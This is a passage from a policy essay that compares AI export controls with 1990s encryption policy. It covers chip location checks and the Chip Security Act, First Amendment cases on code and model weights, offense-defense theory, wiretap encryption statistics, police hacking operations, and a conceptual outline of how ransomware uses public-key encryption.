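Within AI, the idea of a built-in control has gone furthest with chips. Export licenses control who may buy an advanced chip, but officials have trouble tracking it after the sale because it may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. She interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who studied ways to check where chips are.

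A ping-based check estimates how far away a chip is from the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key that identifies the chip, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers, because the signal has to go both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 26 milliseconds. The smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying its key.

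Checking a chip's location by ping is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS. The paper found that developers could probably add such a check through software alone at fairly low cost. Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software, and judged only ping-based checks and physical inspections reliable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise expects checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to end it.

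A usage limit goes further and stops the chip from working under certain conditions. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* describes a proposal for chips that would not start up for unauthorized users. Other limits could require the owner to renew a digital license or restrict how many chips can work together at full speed.

| Mechanism | What it would report | What it would restrict |
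|---|---|---|
| Clipper's access field | The key to a call, to investigators who had both parts of the chip's key | Calls without a valid field |
| Physical inspection | Whether the chips are present on the day of the visit | Nothing |
| Ping-based check | The farthest the chip can be from a trusted server | Nothing |
| Start-up lock | Not necessarily anything | Use in a forbidden place or by a forbidden owner |
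| Remote off-switch | Not necessarily anything | All use, once someone sends the command |

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, concerns detecting diverted chips. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which would let the department accept periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of a mechanism in the chip. Rehman objects that an owner who knew when auditors were coming could move the evidence.

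The bill was close to becoming law by early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

### Nvidia's objection and the supporters' case

On 31 July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether someone could track its H20 chips or turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The company denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later, it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., which was addressed as much to the US government as to the Chinese government.

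Reber argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors run in hospitals, air-traffic systems and data centers, so someone who took over a shared off-switch could do great damage. He compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepts optional software that the owner controls, but not a feature that the owner cannot remove. He writes that Clipper "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors" because it created a central weakness and undermined users' confidence.

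Reber also says that researchers found flaws in Clipper that could have let malicious people tamper with it. But the flaw Blaze found let the chip's own user escape surveillance and did not let outsiders listen to calls. For AI chips, the corresponding danger is that a smuggler who has the hardware defeats the location check, which would make the check useless but would not harm honest customers.

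Supporters say location checks would let officials approve more chip exports. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that officials now have to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign buyers toward Chinese chips, and freer exports, which smugglers exploit. The group also says ping-based checks would not let the government spy on users.

Critics doubt that location is the right thing to measure. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location ping cannot distinguish the two, so it would help against smuggling but not against the remote rentals that the November 2026 rule addresses.

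The industry's technical objection has weakened. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm his account. But around the start of December, the company said it would require foreign firms that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for American government audits. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible, although CSET's researchers did not consider inventory software secure enough on its own.

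### How far Clipper is a guide to chips

A remote off-switch most clearly shares the risk of a single point of failure. An attacker who stole the means of issuing commands could shut down many data centers at once, much as a thief with both of Clipper's key databases could have decrypted any recorded Clipper call. An attacker who compromised a location check might learn where chips are or forge their locations. That would seriously undermine enforcement, but the chips would keep working. A badly written check could still introduce a flaw that attackers use for something else.

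Distrust is a problem for both, as it was for encryption. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia before Congress had required anything, and a law would give suspicious buyers a better reason to worry. Buyers would also have to trust that a mechanism for reporting a chip's location would not later become a way to shut the chip down.

It is less certain whether American companies would lose many sales because of distrust. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that foreign manufacturers began advertising satellites without American parts after Congress put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1998. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales are weak evidence of how buyers would react to location checks, because American rules already kept Nvidia's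 best chips out of China. The checks would matter more to buyers in places like the Gulf and Southeast Asia, who can still choose between suppliers.

Foreign buyers of advanced chips have fewer choices than telephone customers had in 1993, when anyone who disliked the Clipper chip could use free software with a different cipher. A buyer who dislikes a location check needs another chip supplier, and Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia. For now, American companies could impose a modest check and keep most of their foreign buyers, but a burdensome requirement would give other countries one more reason to develop alternatives.

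A location check is also much less intrusive for the customer. Clipper gave the government a way to hear private conversations, whereas a ping reveals only roughly where a piece of equipment is, not what it is doing. The owner of a large data center has usually told the seller the address already. Clipper's record is therefore a strong warning against remote off-switches and a reason to keep location checks narrow, but it does not show that they would fail.

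The comparison with encryption holds for published weights, because anyone with the file can remove a built-in control. For chips, it holds much better for off-switches than for location checks. The comparison fails for hosted models, whose providers already control access, and does not apply to research knowledge, because there is no product to build a control into.

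## Does free-speech law protect code and model weights?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". In the 1990s, Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each argued in court that the encryption export rules violated it, because source code is text that people write and read. An appeals court ruled in Bernstein's favor but withdrew the ruling, and he eventually lost the case without a final decision on whether code is speech. Many accounts wrongly say that he won and established that it is. Whether free-speech law protects model weights is even less certain.

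### Prior restraint and the regulation of function

A prior restraint blocks speech before it happens, usually through a court order or a licensing rule. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards, because officials can use them to suppress something without the public learning what it was, and because people who need a license may censor themselves to stay in favor. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film-censorship case, the Supreme Court required three safeguards: the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove that suppression is justified.

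Courts are more lenient when a rule restricts speech only as a side effect. In 1968, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of David O'Brien, who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government needed people to keep their cards whatever they thought of the draft. Under the O'Brien test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, such a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict no more speech than necessary. A rule aimed at the message itself usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it, and few rules survive it.

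Source code is hard to classify under free-speech law because it has two uses. Programmers read it to learn how a method works, and a program called a compiler can translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that make a computer carry out the method.

### Karn's book and disk

In February 1994, Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which includes source code for several strong ciphers. The department said the book was outside its control, but when he asked about a disk containing the same code, it classed the disk as a munition. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) mocked this distinction, since people abroad could type in the code from the book.

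Karn sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the disk. But he found that officials were restricting it because of what foreign intelligence targets could do with the code, regardless of the ideas it expressed, so he applied the O'Brien test and ruled for the government.

Karn had pointed out that the same ciphers were already available abroad, an argument opponents of AI controls now make about foreign models. Richey replied that Karn was disagreeing with the president's foreign policy, which a court should not second-guess. He added that without the rule, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. He also thought it reasonable to treat the disk differently from the book, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time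 and effort.

An appeals court sent Karn's case back to the lower court in 1997, after the Commerce Department took over regulating encryption exports. In 2000, Karn let the case end without having won in court, because new rules allowed him to export the code. He wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

### What happened to Bernstein's victory

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in less than four pages of source code, and later wrote out the code's steps in English. The State Department told him that he needed a license to export any of the three. In June 1995, after he had sued, it said that the paper did not need one.

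Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a political argument. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is impractical to reverse. He thought this distinction was absurd and used Snuffle to show how to build a cipher from a hash function. He left out the hash function, so the code he submitted could not encrypt anything on its own.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher relied on cryptographers' statements that they use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and compile it to test each other's work. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did. Fletcher answered that expression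 keeps its protection even when it also has a function. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

The scheme also lacked the required safeguards. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply if they referred the application to the president. No court could review the decision.

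Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she took no position on object code. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is more like conduct than speech because most people want the code to protect their messages, not to discuss it. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

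The ruling lasted less than five months and never took effect. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge.

Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. His press release, circulated by McCullagh (2002) in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*, reported that the government had told the judge it would not enforce several parts of the rules. In July 2003, the judge ended the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, says he lacked standing, while his website, cr.yp.to, says the dispute was not ripe. Either way, the judge did not think he faced a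 definite enough threat to bring the case.

The court withdrew the 1999 opinion, so it is not binding precedent, although other judges have cited its reasoning. Even before then, the opinion protected only source code that people use to communicate, and only against a licensing scheme with few safeguards.

### Junger and Corley

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to his class. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but said he would need a license for an electronic version if it contained controlled software.

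In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling that encryption source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It also said that judges should consider the code's function when deciding how much regulation to allow. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would directly reduce them. Because the encryption rules had changed in January 2000, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the new rules met that standard.

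The Junger opinion, unlike the Bernstein opinion, still stands. It binds federal trial courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and the court did not hold that the government had to let Junger publish.

A year later, another appeals court approved a restriction on code. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted DeCSS, a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law against distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order that barred him from posting DeCSS or linking to it. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally. It upheld the order even though DeCSS was already circulating widely on the Internet.

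### Did the lawsuits bring about the 2000 rules?

The Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, and the White House announced its new encryption policy in September. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the ruling would force the government to revisit its whole approach if it remained law, but called that condition "a huge 'if'".

The ruling probably wasn't the main cause of the new policy. The government had already relaxed the rules in December 1998, before any appeals court had ruled against them. The panel's opinion concerned source code, but the new policy also allowed exports of finished retail products, which no judge had ordered. Junger won his case three months after the new rules. Jarvis and Martin's interviews also point mainly to pressure from industry.

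The lawsuits may have had more influence on the lenient treatment of published source code. All three plaintiffs had sued over such code, and the change ended Karn's case and prevented a final appeals ruling in the other two. If the government feared losing in court, it had good reason to give up its weakest claim and keep some control over commercial products. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it.

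### The case against treating weights as speech

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), law professor Rozenshtein argues that these cases do not extend to most releases of weights. Courts protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads a model's billions of numbers for that purpose, and even a skilled engineer has to run the model or analyze it with software to understand it. Rozenshtein therefore considers weights closer to object code, since both mainly give a machine instructions.

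Rozenshtein rejects one possible argument for protecting weights, that people learn about a model by examining them. He uses an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new kind of padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If an object counted as speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it, nearly everything would be speech.

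Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, a court should apply the O'Brien test. A restriction that kept people from using models could also violate their rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though players never read its object code. But he points out that most people use hosted models and do not need the weights.

People want files for 3D-printing guns, like model weights, mostly for what a machine can do with them. In 2016, a federal appeals court let the State Department keep blocking online publication of such files while a lawsuit continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. Rozenshtein notes that the one dissenting judge cited Corley.

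### The case for protection

The strongest opposing argument is based on how researchers use weights. They examine a model's weights to learn how it produces an answer, change some of them, and publish the altered file so that others can check the result. A written description would not let anyone repeat the experiment exactly. In Bernstein, the court valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test a colleague's idea, and AI researchers could make the same case for weights. People need software to interpret a file of weights, but they also need software to interpret a music file, so this does not settle the question.

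Rozenshtein's test also fits poorly with the Junger ruling. He would protect code only where its expressive role outweighs its functional one. The trial judge in Junger's case took much the same approach, and the Sixth Circuit reversed him. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, a plaintiff who showed that researchers communicate through weights could get First Amendment review even if most people download weights only to run the model.

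That would not guarantee the right to publish, as Corley's defeat shows. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. On this view, a law against distributing models with hazardous capabilities would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. But the evidence of harm would matter, because the Sixth Circuit required more than speculation.

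Some writers claim much broader protection. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits government power over publishing and using open models. According to another article in Lawfare, language models are themselves "pure speech" because developers build them from human expression in order to model expressive activity. If courts agreed, restrictions would face strict scrutiny.

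Part of that dispute depends on whether a model's answers are anyone's speech. Salib (2024) says they are not, because a chatbot can produce ideas that neither its developer nor its user has thought of or endorsed, whereas the makers of a video game design it to convey something. Salib would still give some weaker protection to AI as a tool that helps people speak or listen. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the answers are speech, and that treating them otherwise would let the government decide which answers a model may give.

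Courts have only begun to address these questions. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the law as compelled speech. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the judge still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and that the company appealed. Neither judge decided whether a developer may publish weights.

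### From a paper to a hosted model

The speech claim becomes weaker as a release does more by itself and explains less to a human reader.

| What a rule would restrict | Strength of the speech claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A paper describing a method | Very strong | It communicates ideas directly to people |
| Training code | Strong | Programmers read it, but a court may consider what it does |
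| A weights file | Uncertain, and probably weaker | People mostly run it, though researchers also study it and exchange altered versions |
| Access to a hosted model | Uncertain for the provider, stronger for users in the United States | Users rely on it to write and to find information, but receive no file |

A court can let the government block publication of even a paper if it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. In 1979, a judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would cause such damage. A paper explaining how to use a model to build a biological weapon might fall within this exception, but an ordinary paper on training methods would not.

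Training code is closest to what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. It is less useful by itself than a complete encryption program because the user still has to train the model, so a government would have more trouble showing that publication causes immediate harm. A reader can learn much less from weights than from training code, but someone with suitable hardware can run the weights at once.

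First Amendment protection against limits on hosted models depends largely on whom the limits cut off. Americans could challenge a ban on their use of chatbots, even if a model's answers were nobody's speech, because the ban would interfere with their own reading and writing. Foreigners outside the United States generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, but those living in the country can. A provider might claim a right to reach foreign customers, since the Bernstein opinion said that cutting Americans off from a foreign audience restricts their speech. That claim would be much stronger if the model's answers counted as the provider's own speech. The June 2026 order raises the separate question of whether remote use is an export at all.

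### Licensing with safeguards

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes a way for lawmakers to act before the courts decide whether weights are speech. Writing in October, he agreed that the answer was unclear, but argued that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

Under a licensing system with the Freedman safeguards, an agency might decide whether a developer could release a model's weights by applying published criteria, such as the model's measured ability to help someone make a biological weapon, instead of a general judgment about national security. The agency would have to decide within a fixed time. If it refused, the developer could get a prompt hearing, where the government would have to prove that releasing the weights was dangerous.

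These protections would make control harder in some cases. Testers might find a danger only after the deadline, when the weights were already public. Judges would sometimes need to see classified evidence, which the government might be reluctant to share. A short, court-approved extension could reduce the first problem without allowing indefinite delay.

A licensing system without safeguards is risky for the government too. The Bernstein panel refused to repair the encryption rules line by line and held them unconstitutional as they applied to source code. If a future court treated weights as speech, it could strike down a badly designed licensing system, including the parts that covered the most dangerous models. American export law is a poor starting point because in 2018 Congress kept most licensing decisions outside ordinary judicial review. Vagle's approach would require changing that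 rule for weights or creating a separate system.

Governments outside the United States have more freedom to restrict publication. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows national security restrictions that are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. China's constitution also promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it. A clear American right to publish model weights therefore wouldn't guarantee that Chinese open-weight models stay available.

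The comparison with encryption is close for research knowledge, including training code. It holds only partly for published weights, which people rarely read the way they read source code. It is weaker still for hosted models, where the main free-speech question is about using a service, and it fails for chips, which are physical goods.

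## Who gained from the spread of encryption?

Whether restricting a technology makes anyone safer depends on who benefits when it spreads. Most of the benefit from encryption went to ordinary users, whose messages, payments and files became harder to steal. Police and intelligence agencies lost some of their ability to intercept communications, and criminals gained a tool for extortion. American wiretap records suggest that the loss to the police was small until about 2015 and has grown much larger since.

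### What the offense-defense balance measures

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of war developed the idea to explain why conquest was easier in some periods than in others. Glaser and Kaufmann define it in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1, and defense is easier.

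*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) extends the idea to other conflicts, including attacks on computers. It treats each balance as specific to a goal, form of conflict and set of opponents, so the same technology can favor defenders in one contest and attackers in another.

They describe three ways technology can shift a balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computer networks did. It can change what each side achieves with a given effort, as machine guns and barbed wire did in the First World War. Or it can increase both sides' effort, for instance by making weapons cheaper.

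### When publishing knowledge helps attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. They leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so their answer is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could use it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

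Attackers also have to understand the research and apply it, which may take money, equipment and further knowledge. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Publishing code or a finished tool also helps people with less skill.

Publicizing a danger helps defenders who did not already know about it, if an effective fix exists and reaches the people who need it. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers may also find the flaw without help. Publishing it therefore often improves security, provided the software's maker has had time to prepare the patch.

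Other kinds of knowledge are harder to defend against. In 2003, Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. There is hardly any defense against nuclear weapons, and knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter from them.

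### What happens when both sides invest more

A balance can also change when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts by the same proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a program that contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them, and a defender finds *D* and repairs them. If the two search independently, the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. The attacker can therefore expect to have this many flaws that the defender does not know about:

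*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The table gives the result for a program with 10 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. A small defending army leaves gaps the invader can get through, while a large one can cover the whole front.

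Defenders benefit from this pattern only if they can fully protect each weak point and eventually cover all of them. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because the defender's interceptors would start to interfere with one another. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of destroying it. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, or 2.5 hits from 10 missiles and 25 from 100. More spending on both sides then keeps helping the attacker.

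The software model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If they add flaws faster than defenders can find them, defenders may never reach the lower half of the table. Defenders do better if both sides search with similar tools and tend to find the same flaws.

### How encryption protects its users

The defender of a private message is the person who encrypts it, and the attacker is anyone else who tries to read it, whether a thief or a detective with a warrant. Publishing a good cipher clearly helps the defender, because the design is of little use to eavesdroppers without the key. Users can protect themselves as soon as they and their correspondents have the program, and a software company can give it to millions of people in an update.

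Research on how to break ciphers is different, because it helps eavesdroppers until users switch to something better. The NSA's early objections to publication covered both kinds of research. When the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt stronger ciphers, it was the attacker, and publication hurt it by improving other people's defenses.

More computing power on both sides favors the user from the start, because a slightly longer key cancels out a much faster search. This applies only to the cipher. An attacker can still guess a password, break into a phone or get the message from its recipient. Denning and Baugh (1997), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, cite a specialist at AccessData, a company that recovered locked files. He said that 90 percent of the systems his field defeated had failed somewhere other than the encryption.

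Many people who never chose to use encryption benefited from it. Kehl and colleagues, who support strong encryption, list online banking, shopping, medical records and tax filing among the services that came to depend on it. Engineers use it to manage distant servers safely, and it keeps thieves from reading the data on a stolen phone. The American government has paid for censorship-evading software that relies on strong encryption. Nobody knows how much of the growth in online business would have happened with weaker protection, but banks and shops could hardly have sent customers' details over an open network with no protection at all.

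### What officials feared in the 1990s

Law-enforcement officials expected the spread of encryption to do serious harm. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told senators in July 1997 that encryption without a way in for the authorities "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". A letter from the Office of the Attorney General used the same words. In *Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997), he reported that encryption had frustrated 12 of the FBI's court-approved interceptions in 1996, up from 5 in 1995. Computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140 over three years.

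Freeh did not want encryption that the police could not open to become standard, because criminals would then have it without any effort. He did not claim that key escrow would stop every criminal from using other products.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, was the only prominent researcher who publicly supported the Clipper chip, according to Foley. Two months after Freeh's testimony, she and William Baugh gave the Senate the results of their survey of investigators. Encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about, but it had stopped a few, including two into thefts of intellectual property and one into counterfeiting. Police had also been unable to open an electronic organizer that might have identified a man suspected of molesting a boy.

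Freeh's examples included the spy Aldrich Ames, whom Russian intelligence told to encrypt his files, and the terrorist Ramzi Yousef, whose laptop held encrypted plans to blow up 11 airliners. Denning and Baugh reported that the authorities had got past the encryption in both cases, and that Yousef could have been convicted on other evidence.

Denning and Baugh still thought encryption could become a serious threat to law enforcement. They estimated it appeared in 250 to 500 American computer investigations a year, a number growing by 50 to 100 percent annually. Breaking it sometimes took months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They predicted the effect on the police would depend mainly on what companies built into popular products, since many criminals would not bother to install anything extra.

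### How often encryption stops investigators

Federal law requires the courts' administrative office to publish yearly figures on wiretaps in criminal cases. For many years, these figures gave little support to official warnings about encryption. The Mercatus Center (2016), a research group that favors free markets, found that investigators encountered encryption they could not break in only 15 of the 32,539 wiretap orders reported from 2001 to 2014. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) made the same argument with the figures for 2015.

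That argument no longer works. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, investigators met encryption in 525 wiretaps that year (229 state and 296 federal) and could not read the messages in 486 of them.

| Period | Wiretaps authorized | Met encryption | Share | Investigators could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 | 0.5% | 15 |
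| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% | At least 4 |
| 2024 | About 2,300 | 608 | 27% | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% | 486 |

The 2025 share may be too low, because prosecutors had not sent usable reports on 329 of the wiretaps. Excluding those wiretaps, the share would be about 37 percent.

The timing fits Denning and Baugh's prediction. The government lifted most export limits in 2000, but encryption rarely interfered with wiretaps until companies made it automatic and people under investigation no longer had to do anything to get it. Apple began encrypting iPhones by default in 2014, and WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its more than one billion users in 2016.

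The counts do not measure how many investigations failed. A wiretap that encounters encryption may also pick up ordinary calls and texts. Arrests from wiretaps rose 3 percent in 2025, to 5,633, although judges authorized 24 percent fewer wiretaps. Investigators may also have stopped applying for wiretaps that they expected to be useless, and the figures would not include those cases. The recent fall in applications is not good evidence of this, though, because much of it came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog in 2024.

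The evidence on locked phones is worse. In January 2018, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year despite having legal authority. The true number was between 1,000 and 2,000, as Meyer (2018) reported in *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases*. The bureau blamed programming errors for the overcount. ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones* gives an internal estimate of about 1,200 and says the FBI had begun an audit. In August 2022, Techdirt (2022), a technology blog hostile to the bureau's position, complained that the FBI had still not released a corrected count.

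More than a thousand locked phones could still mean many unsolved crimes. But the mistake made the FBI's count roughly four to eight times too high while Wray was using it to ask for new powers, and nobody outside the bureau could check it.

### Other ways to get the evidence

Investigators who cannot break a cipher can often get the evidence another way. In the 1990s, suspects sometimes gave up their keys, and in other cases police found the keys on disks or guessed the passwords. Police also used printed copies, witnesses and hidden microphones.

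Since then, phones and online services have produced far more metadata, information about a message other than its content, such as who sent it, when and from where. Encrypting a message usually leaves much of this visible to the company that carries it. Phone companies also record which masts a phone has used, so police can trace a suspect's movements. Some writers therefore speak of a "golden age of surveillance". Tom's Hardware's *The FBI Pushed For Anti-Encryption Legislation Using False Data* contrasts this view with the FBI's warnings. But metadata may show that two suspects talked without showing what they planned, and some services, such as Signal, keep very little of it.

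With a court's permission, police can also hack a suspect's device and read messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. In 2015, the FBI took over a hidden website for sharing images of child abuse, kept it running for about two weeks, and used it to send visitors a program that revealed their internet addresses. The search, done under one warrant, reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries.

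The following year, the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case when an outside company found a way in. Kris notes in *The FBI's Mistake on Encryption* (2018) that the Justice Department's inspector general later found that the bureau had gone to court before confirming that it could not open the phone itself. Kris, a former Justice Department official, discloses that his firm advises technology companies.

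In 2020, European police hacked the entire network of EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones. Criminals made up a large share of its customers. French investigators found its servers in France and, working with Dutch police, sent the phones software that copied users' messages. They read the messages for more than two months before the company discovered the intrusion and told its customers to throw their phones away. Europol, the European police agency, said the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests by June 2023.

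The FBI went further and ran its own encrypted phone service. An informant who was developing a phone called ANOM for criminals offered it to the bureau in 2018. The FBI and Australian police then had a hidden key attached to every message so they could read a copy. Clipper had proposed similar access for everyone, but openly. Criminals bought about 12,000 of the ANOM phones, and police in several countries announced more than 800 arrests in June 2021.

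These operations show that police can still investigate organized crime despite strong encryption. But they are poor substitutes for an ordinary wiretap, because they took several countries years of work and targeted services with many criminal customers. If suspects use the same messaging app as everyone else, police cannot take over the network without reading innocent people's messages too. Hacking also gives the authorities a reason to keep software flaws secret, which leaves other users exposed.

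### Ransomware

Ransomware is the clearest case of encryption as a weapon. After breaking into a computer, the attacker encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. An early version, in 1989, used secret-key encryption, so specialists could recover the key from the program itself. Adam Young and Moti Yung showed in 1996 how public-key cryptography removed that weakness:

1. The attacker creates a public and a private key, and puts only the public key in the program.
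2. On the victim's computer, the program makes a new secret key and encrypts the files with it.
3. It encrypts that secret key with the attacker's public key and deletes the original.
4. Only the attacker's private key, which never touches the victim's computer, can recover the secret key.

Ransomware relies on the same feature of encryption that lets a customer send a secret to a bank. It allows a criminal to lock a hospital's records without leaving behind the key that unlocks them. By industry estimates, victims paid more than $1 billion in ransoms in 2023, and lost work and repairs cost more than the ransoms. Digital currencies such as Bitcoin helped ransomware grow because criminals could collect large payments from abroad without using a bank.

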